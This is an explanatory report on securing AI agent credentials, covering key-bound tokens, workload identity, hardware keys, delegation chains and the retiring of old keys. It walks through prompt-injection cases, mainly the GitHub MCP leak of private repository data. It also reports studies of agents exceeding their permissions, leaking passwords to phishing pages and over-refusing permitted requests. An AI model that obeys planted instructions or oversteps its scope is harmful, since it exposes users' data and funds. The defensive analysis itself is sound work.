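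The authorization server's signing key is also a kind of master key, because a thief who has it could often issue new tokens and bind them to the thief's own key pair. Using separate signing keys can limit this risk. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic engineer, proposes that a platform hosting many agents use a separate issuer for each customer's agents. A stolen issuer key would then expose only that customer's agents.

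### Workload identity

Giving each agent its own key by hand is impractical for large organizations. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, such as service accounts, that found 144 for every human identity. Workload identity automates the job by having the platform confirm the identity of each workload, or running program, that it hosts.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is the best-established system. When an agent starts, a local component checks facts such as where the agent is running and who deployed it. If these match the company's policy, the agent receives a name, a short-lived credential and often a new key pair. The system replaces the credential and any key pair before they expire. Agents usually get their first token by showing a permanent secret stored in a configuration file, and SPIFFE removes the need for that secret.

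SPIFFE doesn't guarantee proof of possession, though, because one of its three kinds of credential, the JWT-SVID, is a short-lived bearer token. The certificate version works with mutual TLS. A reviewer who hears that an agent "uses SPIFFE" needs to ask which kind it uses.

The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is drafting proof tokens for requests that pass through proxies. The agent holds a Workload Identity Token, which names it and contains its public key. For each message, the agent signs a second token that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the Workload Identity Token. This works much like DPoP, but the key belongs to a named workload, and the format also suits message queues and other systems that don't use HTTP.

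Otsuka and colleagues rate WIMSE and SPIFFE together as production-ready, the only entry in their comparison of standards with that rating. This is fair for SPIFFE, which Prakash notes is in production at Uber, Stripe and Netflix. But the WIMSE group was still discussing whether certificates for mutual TLS should contain a DNS name at an IETF meeting in July 2026, so the rating is generous for WIMSE.

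The drawback is that a company needs servers to register workloads, components to check them and a certificate authority. Prakash also argues that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents, but gives no measurements and is proposing a competing protocol. Kasselman and colleagues say that provisioning must handle rapid turnover and cite SPIFFE as a proven way to automate it. Ganesan makes the more practical objection that workload identity works poorly on developers' laptops because no central platform starts the agents there.

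Workload identity therefore fits companies that run many agents on servers they manage. It "authenticates the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, so it does not verify how an agent behaves.

### Keys held in secure hardware

Every option that relies on a private key fails if a thief copies that key, so the safest place for it is hardware that signs without releasing it. Many PCs have a suitable chip, called a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), and Apple's computers have the Secure Enclave. Ganesan proposes four assurance levels, so that a service can set a minimum without understanding each manufacturer's technology:

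| Level | Where the private key is |
|---|---|
| 0 | in ordinary software |
| 1 | in the system's keystore without hardware isolation, or covered only by cloud workload identity |
| 2 | in dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM |
| 3 | in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code |

A service could then require level 2 for publishing software, for example, and accept level 1 for reading it.

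Hardware keys work best with server nonces. Without the nonces, an intruder who can make the hardware sign can collect proofs dated in the future and use them after losing access.

The next table compares the options for four kinds of thief. It assumes that every service makes the checks it should.

| Credential | Copied a token from a log | Runs a dishonest server that received the token | Copied all the agent's files | Can run code as the agent |
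|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | can use it for up to an hour | can use it elsewhere for up to an hour | may be able to keep renewing it | has full use |
| Token for one service | can use it at that service | can't use it elsewhere | can use it at that service | has full use |
| Certificate-bound or DPoP token, key in a file | nothing | nothing | can use it until someone revokes it or it expires | has full use |
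| The same, with workload identity | nothing | nothing | can use it until the short-lived credential expires | has full use |
| The same, with the key in hardware | nothing | nothing | nothing | has full use while on the machine |

None of the options does much against the last kind of thief, so a stronger credential still needs spending caps and narrow scopes.

A key protected by hardware can't be copied, even for backup, so if the machine breaks, the agent has to be enrolled again. Moving an agent from a laptop to the cloud also requires a new key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware protection where it is available but don't require it. It is easiest to justify for agents that can move money, publish software or change production systems.

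### The Agent Authenticator proposal

People can already use a hardware-backed credential called a passkey, a key pair that replaces the password for one website. The browser matches each key to its site, so even a convincing fake site gets nothing it can use. But each use requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint scan, which an agent working overnight can't provide.

In November 2026, Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed an equivalent for agents called the Agent Authenticator. It is a separate program that holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and decides whether to sign. The design treats the agent itself as untrusted, including the model and any program the agent starts. For an agent that pays invoices, it would work roughly like this:

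1. The payment service sends a nonce. The authenticator creates a key pair for this agent and this service only, and returns evidence of how well the hardware protects the private key.
2. A person reads a plain-language description of what the agent may do and signs it with their own passkey. This document, the mandate, lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
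3. When the agent wants to log in, the service sends a challenge. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs the challenge together with the service's address, the action and a counter.
4. If the mandate requires approval, the authenticator first sends a summary of that one action to the person's phone, and the person signs it.
5. The service checks everything and issues a short-lived token that works only with DPoP proofs from the agent's key.

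In step 3, the trusted software that launched the agent takes the address from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey, so the model can't choose it. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to contact an impostor, the software will have no key for the impostor's address.

The counter would also help reveal a copied key. Suppose the last signature was number 41 and a thief with a copy signs number 42. When the real authenticator then signs its own number 42, the service detects that the counter hasn't risen and revokes the credential. The thief gets in once, but a prox card system would never have detected the copy.

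Ganesan applies the design to five real incidents and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained two. The blocked incidents include two described earlier, the leaks in Comment and Control and the theft of credentials through Nx, because the agents' environment and the developers' disks would have held no readable secrets. These are judgments based on incident reports, not test results. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, measured its speed or usability, or formally verified the protocol.

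The design is probably weakest on the laptop. The hardware can't identify which program requested a signature, and most desktop operating systems can't prove it either. So the authenticator has to rely on a software check that it launched the requesting process, which an intruder with administrator rights can defeat. People may also start approving requests without reading them after seeing many. An agent that follows a malicious instruction can still misuse any service its mandate covers.

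Adoption is another obstacle, since services must add support for checking mandates and hardware evidence. For services that don't, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token and use it without exposing it to the model. That removes one place where a thief could read the token, but a token copied from elsewhere can still be reused. For now, the proposal is more useful as a list of properties to look for than as something to install.

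### Delegation through several agents

Each credential so far has belonged to one agent calling one service. If that agent hands part of its job to another, sharing its credential lets the second agent do everything the first could. Otsuka and colleagues identify the central gap in accountability as the lack of a deployed standard for checking longer chains of delegation.

OAuth partly addresses this with token exchange, in which an agent trades its token for a new one that can name both the user and the agent acting for them. Because the new token can identify both, Prakash's claim that the exchange leaves no record of the original chain seems too strong. A better-founded objection is that only the authorization server can narrow the permissions, so agents at different companies need servers that trust each other.

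Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets each agent narrow the permissions itself. The person or system that starts the task signs a first block listing what the whole chain may do. Each agent that delegates adds and signs a block of its own, which can only reduce the permissions. In one of the paper's examples, they shrink like this:

| Signed by | Given to | Permitted tools | Spending limit |
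|---|---|---|---|
| the root authority | orchestrator | all | $5.00 |
| orchestrator | research agent | search, browse | $0.50 |
| research agent | temporary agent | search | $0.10 |

If the temporary agent tries to browse, the tool server refuses, because it checks every block in the chain. It can do this without contacting an authorization server. (Singla (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, describes a separate protocol with the same name.)

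Prakash's tests suggest that the checks add little data or delay. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and in ten runs with a real language model, AIP took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%. The tests ran on a single machine, so a real network would add delays, but the model would still take most of the time.

AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which were six attacks repeated 100 times each. This shows that the software applies its rules consistently, but it shows little about attacks nobody thought of. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The two they missed were exceeding a limit on the number of delegations and leaving out the reason for delegating. Both rules originated with AIP, so other tokens wouldn't be expected to enforce them.

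The replay test used tokens that had already expired. Prakash acknowledges that AIP's tokens alone don't stop someone from replaying one that is still valid. The agent sends the whole chain with each tool call, without any fresh value from the tool server. The signatures prove who delegated what to whom, but they don't prove that the sender is the agent named in the last block, so in practice anyone who copies a valid chain can use it like a bearer token.

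The spending limits apply to each token, not to a running total, so a thief who reuses a 10-cent token 1,000 times could spend $100 unless another system keeps count. The first version also has no working revocation and relies instead on tokens that expire in less than an hour.

Chains like these are worth considering when several companies' agents share a task and someone will later need to know who authorized each step. A developer who adopts one should add a proof of possession at each call. Ganesan's mandates narrow in the same way but require a protected key for every agent in the chain. This would prevent this kind of replay but require much more machinery.

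### What the standards bodies have settled

DPoP and certificate-bound tokens are finished standards, but guidance on using them for agents is still changing. The IETF's WIMSE group adopted the guide by Kasselman and colleagues, and a new draft replaced it in September 2026. Prakash and Otsuka's team criticized early versions for leaving security sections marked "TODO". The July version has a short security section that mostly refers readers to the standards the guide combines. Its firmest rule for agents is that the language model must not have access to any credentials.

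In the United States, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. NIST (2026) asked the public which standards organizations use, what problems agents pose that other software doesn't, and how to limit prompt injection. Comments closed on April 2, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, now offers a summary of them and invites further comments as new material appears. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.)

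A buyer therefore can't yet ask a vendor to meet a NIST guideline on agent credentials. They can ask whether the service supports DPoP (RFC 9449), whether it requires nonces that it issues, whether it refuses a bound token sent without a proof, and how many machines hold the same private key. They can check the first three answers with a test account. They will probably have to take the vendor's word for the last, or see how the vendor deploys its agents.

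## Guarding against misuse that needs no copied key

An agent can keep its private key in hardware, sign a fresh nonce for every request and still give a company's files to a stranger. A thief has to copy or take a prox card because the card makes no decisions, but an agent acts on what it reads, so a stranger can use prompt injection to make it misuse its own credential. Proof of possession then succeeds because the right holder is signing.

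Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. It occurs when a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In the classic case, retold in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept its statistics there. A user asked it to save debugging output under the name of another file in that directory. The compiler overwrote the file, which the user had no permission to change.

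*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this threat separately from token theft: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The service that receives the request can't easily detect the misuse. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who called it, but not that a stranger's email prompted the call.

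The closest parallel with cards is a relay attack, in which an attacker passes messages between a challenge-response card and a distant reader without copying the card. *Keep Your Enemies Close*, by Drimer and Murdoch, examines this danger for payment smartcards. *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, by Francillon, Danev and Capkun, reports tests on 10 car models from 8 manufacturers, using a relay method that works even with strong authentication and encryption.

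### The GitHub MCP case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the best-known example with agents, a demonstration from May 2025. Two researchers connected an agent to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The test account owned several private repositories and a public one with a simple game. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for the agent.

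When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and published some of their contents in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. These included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

Nobody stole the token. The agent had permission both to read the private repositories and to open the pull request, so GitHub had no reason to refuse either request. Invariant Labs concludes that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem alone.

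In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison identifies three ingredients of this leak: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Any measure that removed one of them would have stopped it.

| Measure | Would it have stopped this leak? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Key-bound or short-lived token | no, because the agent was the rightful holder | the same leak |
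| Token for the public repository only | yes, because the agent could not have read the private ones | damage to the public repository |
| Read-only access | yes, because the agent could not have opened a pull request | a leak through some other tool |
| One repository per session | yes | misuse within that repository |
| Hiding text written by outsiders | yes, if the attacker was an outsider | instructions from a collaborator, or in text from another tool |
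| Scanning outgoing text for credentials | no, because a salary isn't a credential | leaks of any other private data |
| Approval of each action | only if the owner read the pull request first | whatever the owner approves without reading |

GitHub later added some of these. In August 2025, it announced that its server would scan what agents send to public repositories and block any credentials it detected (GitHub, 2025). GitHub acknowledged that the scan won't stop leaks of other data. In December, it introduced an optional "lockdown mode", which hides issues and comments on public repositories from the agent unless their author has permission to change the code (GitHub, 2025). This would have hidden the malicious issue, but it would also hide most bug reports from strangers, and collecting those is a large part of what a public project's issue list is for.

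Ganesan judges that the Agent Authenticator would have contained the leak, because the owner's mandate would name the repositories the agent may use. But an owner who wants help with both the public and private projects would name them all, and the leak would then fall within the mandate.

### How often planted instructions work

The demonstration shows that such an attack can succeed, but not how often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants planted instructions in emails, files and web pages that agents read while doing ordinary tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user.

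The participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But even at 0.5%, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and an attacker who posts instructions in public can reach many agents with little effort.

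Those models are now old. The organizers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested newer models for Anthropic, using 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports these results:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, gave in to 19.03% of the attempts with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on.
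- Three Claude models averaged 0.09% without extra safeguards. With Anthropic's own automatic check, none of the attempts succeeded.

Anthropic commissioned the test and competes with OpenAI, which released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the article appeared. The attacks were also fixed in advance, using an older Claude model. The newer models and the check resisted all of these attacks, but an attacker who could keep adjusting the text might do better.

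### Narrow scope

When the service enforces a token's scope, even persuasive planted text cannot widen it. If the token in the GitHub case had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have used it to read the private ones, whatever the attacker wrote.

Leaving the decision to the model works much less well. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of office scenarios. The same request is permitted in one version of each pair and forbidden in the other, and a model passes only if it carries out the permitted request and not the forbidden one. In one pair, a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list to someone. A verified colleague wrote the memo in one version, and an unverified outsider did in the other.

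The team inspected four open-source agent programs, and none gives the model the user's permissions or the verified author of a document. Without this information, the models passed only 5.8% of pairs of requests and carried out both requests in 55%. With it, they refused 86% of the forbidden requests, up from 40%, and passed 49% of pairs. The researchers calculated that if a check outside the model also blocked every forbidden action, the pass rate would rise to 63%. The remaining failures would all be permitted requests that the models didn't complete.

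For many of the pairs, the outside check only needs to look up whether the user is allowed to do what the agent is attempting. A narrow token works in the same way. Neither helps with the memo, because the user is allowed to send the contact list in both versions. The right answer depends on who wrote the memo, so a check would have to trace which text led to the action. Siu and colleagues found nothing that does this in the four programs.

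Agents also exceed their permissions when nobody is attacking them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each designed to have a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email had the contact details it needed but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The models that completed the most tasks took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs.

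Cao and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of ordinary behaviour. Their audit of 20 tasks found that the permitted route worked in only 70% of them, so some of the forbidden steps may have been hard to avoid. Even so, if an email agent doesn't need access to the manager's mailbox, its credential shouldn't open it.

### A key that the model cannot read

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key. When the model requests an action, the broker adds the key and sends the request. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a broker that also controls which actions are allowed. Its design assumes that the attacker can influence the agent's text but hasn't taken control of the machine.

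A broker prevents the kind of disclosure that started the METR theft, because an agent can't reveal a key it can't read. Disclosure seems to be common. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the agent social network Moltbook, found 572 strings that look like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. Some may be examples or fakes, since the researchers only matched patterns.

The broker also has to keep the key away from the agent's add-ons. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) analysed 17,022 skills, third-party packages that give an agent new abilities. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found. These messages expose credentials because developers print them while testing, and the agent's software feeds everything a skill prints into the model's context.

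*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a broker sold by the researchers' own company, Corvic. Code in the agent's environment made an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers could not find the key in the environment variables, the files they checked or the request as the code prepared it. The broker also did not send the key to three unrelated test servers. It passed all 16 checks, but this is encouraging but limited evidence because the researchers did not try redirects or a compromised destination.

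The researchers estimate that a broker reduces the risk of a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4 on their 25-point scale, but the risk of a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. They based these scores on judgment, not measurement. The GitHub case supports the scores, since a broker would have added the token both to the request that read the private files and to the one that published them.

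### Destinations fixed outside the model

A model that does hold a password may send it to the wrong place. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models made-up account details and measured whether they submitted any to fake login pages. In one setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the other, the user only asked it to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email. Each fake page had a genuine counterpart, to show whether the agent could still do legitimate work.

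The table gives the results for six of the models. "Genuine requests missed" is the share of genuine requests for which the agent submitted no form.

| Model | Leaked, asked to log in | Genuine requests missed | Leaked, sorting inbox | Genuine requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
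| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of the runs in which the user asked it to log in.

The scoring in the last column is harsh, because an agent that is only sorting mail might reasonably leave a login to its owner. The test also counts an unencrypted page at the correct address as a wrong destination. Opus 4.8 submitted details to 90.6% of these pages when asked to log in. They were one of eight equally common kinds of fake, so they account for about 11 of its 31.2 percentage points.

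An ordinary program can compare two addresses exactly and refuse any unencrypted connection, so it makes sense for a program, rather than the model, to decide where a credential is sent. Corvic's broker adds a key only to requests for the address that an administrator has configured. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator also doesn't let the model make this choice. A fake login page then receives no credential, even if it fools the model.

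The remaining danger is that an agent uses the right service but sends something to the wrong recipient. In the GitHub case, every request went to GitHub. An agent that can reach only one bank can still pay the wrong person there. The fixed destination therefore has to include the payee, repository or mailbox as well as the web address. Anthropic's automatic check does something similar for code by looking at whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads anything.

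### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve risky actions takes the decision away from the model, but only if the person reads the request. In the GitHub case, the agent's program asked for confirmation before each action by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more informative controlled study, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

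| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 937 (89%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from the six commands that a tester stopped and the automatic check allowed. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, which suggests that the number of requests is a large part of the problem.

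Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. It makes sense to reserve approval for rare actions that are hard to undo, and to show the person the actual recipient and content, so they can see, for example, that a routine-looking pull request contains the owner's salary.

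The automatic check also made mistakes, missing 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. In a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What the limits cost

People deploy agents to save themselves work, and every limit can get in the way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls running an agent in an isolated environment safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Invariant Labs makes a similar complaint about fixed token permissions, though it sells a more flexible alternative. Among business customers who adopted Anthropic's automatic check, those using it complete about 25% more pull requests, which suggests that approval requests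 had been slowing people down. (The most productive developers may also be the keenest to switch.)

People may turn off a limit that annoys them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

The objection is convincing against both approving every action and just telling the model to be careful. When users in the inbox test phrased their requests cautiously, the five closed-source models completed at most 4.2% of the genuine tasks. Refusing a fake page can also leave the user's real business undone. When a phishing email concerned a real bill or account problem and the correct address was available elsewhere, the best of the seven models avoided the fake and logged in at the genuine site in only 27.7% of cases overall. An instruction to release details only to an account's official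 domain raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate from 2.2% to 34.4% but didn't improve GPT-5-mini's.

It is weaker against limits outside the model. In Siu and colleagues' test, the models failed about 37% to 39% of permitted requests regardless of what information they had, often because the data seemed sensitive. A check that blocks only forbidden actions doesn't add to those failures. For 86% of the tasks they analysed, Cao and colleagues found at least one run that succeeded while staying within bounds, so most of the forbidden steps were unnecessary. Ahmed and colleagues found that giving agents the official addresses, with an instruction to compare them, reduced leaks and increased completed logins for five of the seven models.

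Narrow scopes still take time to set up and keep current, and a scope that is too narrow will stop a legitimate job. But they can reduce the number of approvals. Suppose a billing agent makes 40 payments a day. If a person has to approve each one, they see 200 requests in a working week and will probably stop reading them. If the payment service lets the agent pay listed suppliers up to $500 without asking, the person might see only two or three requests a week, for new suppliers and larger bills. A malicious invoice could still make the agent pay a listed supplier twice, but the agent couldn't pay an attacker who isn't on the list unless the person approved the payment.

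## Withdrawing the old keys

Moving an agent to a stronger credential protects little until the service stops accepting the old one. Suppose a billing agent now uses a key-bound token, but its old API key is still in a log. Anyone who reads the log can use that key as long as the service accepts it.

Suppose a company moves 60 agents, each with its own API key, over 90 days. Staff can revoke all the old keys on the last day, or revoke each key as soon as its agent has moved.

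| Day | Agents moved | Old keys that still work, if revoked together | Old keys that still work, if revoked one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 60 | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If the company revokes all 60 old keys together on day 90, it could report on day 60 that it had moved 95% of its agents while a thief could still use every old key. A key-day is one key working for one day, so this plan leaves 60 × 90 = 5,400 key-days of exposure. Revoking each key when its agent moves leaves about 1,590, which is 70% fewer, if the agents move at a steady pace within each month. Each agent needs its own key for this to work. If five agents share one, staff can't revoke it until the last of the five has moved.

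Doors have the same problem. IPVM's *HID Standard Profile Makes 13.56 MHz SE / Seos As Vulnerable* (2023) explains how readers that still accept old card formats can undo the gain from newer cards. HID told IPVM that it recommends disabling old formats a site doesn't use. In the comments, one integrator guessed that HID leaves old formats on because installers would otherwise complain that "the reader doesn't work".

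### How the US government withdrew a fixed identifier

US federal employees and contractors carry a smart card called the PIV (Personal Identity Verification) card. NIST specifies it in the standard FIPS 201, first issued in February 2005. Each card contains a Cardholder Unique Identifier, or CHUID, which includes a number for the card and the issuer's digital signature.

In CHUID authentication, a door system read this identifier and treated it as proof of who was at the door. The signature could show that a real issuer had created the CHUID and that nobody had altered it. But the signature was the same at every reading, so a copy of the CHUID included a valid signature.

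NIST withdrew CHUID authentication in two stages. In August 2013, FIPS 201-2 deprecated the method and rated it as giving "little or no" assurance of the cardholder's identity. Systems that still used it had to verify the signature, but this evidently did not raise the rating. In January 2022, FIPS 201-3 removed the method (NIST, *FIPS 201-3 Approved and Published*, 2022).

At a workshop on the draft, Ferraiolo explained the terms "deprecated" and "removed" in *PIV Card Enhancements and Associated Authentication Mechanisms*. Agencies may keep using a deprecated feature but should phase it out in future systems, since the next revision will probably remove it. They must not use a removed feature.

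Under these definitions, NIST removes a feature only after an earlier revision has deprecated it. Agencies therefore get a warning, but NIST can't withdraw a feature until it publishes another revision. NIST calls each revision a five-year review, but the one that removed CHUID authentication came eight years and five months after the previous one. Agencies also had no date to budget for, because the removal was set for "the next revision."

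NIST attributes the delay to how slowly agencies have changed their door systems. While planning the third revision, NIST had expected agencies to have moved to PKI-CAK, a stronger method in which the card signs a challenge from the reader, but only a few were doing so. NIST's *The Third Revision of FIPS 201* attributes the slow adoption of PIV cards at doors partly to old door systems and partly to how rarely agencies replace them.

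The cards themselves were probably an obstacle only briefly. FIPS 201-2 required every card to carry the necessary keys and certificates, and cards issued under the earlier rules lasted at most five years. If agencies had adopted the standard at once, the last cards without those keys would have expired by August 2018. Even with a year's delay, nearly every cardholder would have had a suitable card before NIST removed the old method. The readers and the systems behind them took longer because they had no comparable expiry date.

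NIST added a second replacement in 2022, based on an encrypted channel between card and reader. Ferraiolo expected it to reach the market sooner because some cards already supported such a channel. But NIST had noted in its planning paper that few commercial door systems did, so this option also depended on new equipment at the door.

NIST removed the use of the CHUID as proof of identity, but every card must still carry it because a door system needs a number to look up what the cardholder may open. With the newer method, the card first proves that it holds its private key, and the system then uses the number as an identifier. A company withdrawing API keys can likewise keep a non-secret account number for its logs and permissions, as long as no service accepts that number as proof of identity.

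### Companies that still support prox cards

Private companies don't have to meet such a standard, and many still support the older cards. *Access control survey shows continuing rise in biometrics, mobile, AI* (Giorgi, 2024) reports on a survey that HID ran with IFSEC Insider from November 2023 to January 2024. Of more than 1,200 respondents, one in three worked at companies that still supported 125 kHz prox cards, more than 20 years after HID began selling a card with cryptography.

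Nearly 30% still used magnetic stripes. 15% had HID's iCLASS cards and 19% had MIFARE Classic, both first-generation contactless cards. Among the newer cards, 18% used HID's Seos and 16% used MIFARE DESFire. These six shares add up to about 131%, so some companies must have supported more than one kind of card.

HID distributed the survey by email, through media outlets and social media, and through its own teams, so the respondents are not a random sample. The results could overstate or understate how many companies still use prox, because people who read security publications may upgrade sooner than most, but HID's customers are more likely than other people to own its old cards. HID also sells the replacements. The survey counts a company that supports prox at one warehouse the same as one that uses it at every door, so it doesn't show that a third of doors accept prox cards.

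Even so, the result fits the prediction, based on the card's history, that verifiers would keep accepting the old credential long after better ones existed. The federal case suggests this can happen even when a central authority has rated the old method nearly worthless.

### What MCP has required since 2024

MCP's rules have changed much faster than FIPS 201. Its maintainers identify each revision of the specification by date:

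| Revision | Main change to authentication and authorization |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | Neither is part of the core specification. Clients and servers may agree on their own method. |
| March 26, 2025 | The specification adds a framework based on OAuth 2.1. |
| June 18, 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token, and servers must check that a token is meant for them. |
| November 25, 2025 | Programs get a new preferred way to register with an authorization server. |
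| July 28, 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server has answered, if the response names it, and must keep each server's credentials separate. |

The first entry comes from Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), the June 2025 rule for clients from its *Key Changes* (2025), and the July 2026 changes from its *Key Changes* (2026).

From March 2025, OAuth 2.1 is mandatory only for servers that follow the authorization rules, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as mandatory for HTTP-based authentication. The March text in Model Context Protocol (2025) makes authorization optional and adds that HTTP implementations that support it "should" follow the rules, which, unlike "must", allows exceptions for good reasons. The July 2026 revision keeps both points. A remote server that accepts a static API key or requires no credential can therefore be a valid MCP server. About seven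 in ten of the servers Zhou and colleagues counted did one or the other.

The July changes deal mainly with a client that uses several authorization servers, one of which is dishonest. That server might trick the client into sending it a code or token that an honest server issued, and the new checks make this harder. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization refinements in the revision and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept, since OAuth users have known about these problems for years.

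The revision describes a client's credentials as "bound to the authorization server that issued them", which means that the client must not use them with a different authorization server. "Bound" is easy to misread as "key-bound", but this is a rule for honest clients, and a thief can ignore it.

The current Model Context Protocol rules also require authorization servers to replace refresh tokens for programs that can't keep a secret. But they only recommend that servers keep access tokens short-lived, and those are still bearer tokens.

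### Key-bound tokens in MCP

Key-bound tokens that use DPoP, a method of signing a fresh proof for each request, are still a draft in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), not part of its core specification or an official extension. MCP's two official authorization extensions are for programs that run without a user present and for companies that want to control access through their own login systems.

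The first extension includes a form of proof of possession. A program can get a token by signing a short statement instead of sending a permanent secret. The Model Context Protocol recommends this method because the program never transmits its signing key. Signing protects the request for the token, but not the access token itself.

In their roadmap, last updated on November 16, 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers make DPoP a priority. They acknowledge that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They plan to finalize the DPoP specification and then promote its adoption, but the group that will do this is still forming.

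The next revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is due on March 30, 2027, delayed from December 2026. The maintainers' review closes in mid-January. In late November, MCP's index of accepted and final proposals included none for DPoP. DPoP could still make it into the revision, but a buyer shouldn't plan on it.

If DPoP becomes an extension, developers will have to switch it on, because MCP's extensions are always off by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, when a client lacks an extension, the server can either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request. Falling back keeps old clients working, but it also lets in a thief whose software doesn't declare support for DPoP, unless the server still refuses bound tokens that arrive without a proof.

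### Notice periods and deadlines

Until 2026, MCP had no regular way to retire a feature. Model Context Protocol describes two earlier failures. The maintainers labelled an old connection method "deprecated" without setting a removal date, and they removed a way of grouping requests one revision after adding it, without a notice period.

The July 2026 revision introduced a policy that a feature must normally stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal. This minimum gives developers time to change their software, but it doesn't limit how long an old feature may last. Someone withdrawing a weak credential also needs a deadline for removing it, because every extra month gives a thief more time to use a copy.

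The policy already applies to Dynamic Client Registration, a now-deprecated part of authorization that lets programs register automatically with an authorization server. Under the twelve-month minimum, the maintainers could remove it in late July 2027 at the earliest. Until then, it remains available for authorization servers that don't support the newer method, and its old problems remain too. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in this kind of registration on 96.6% of the 119 servers they tested.

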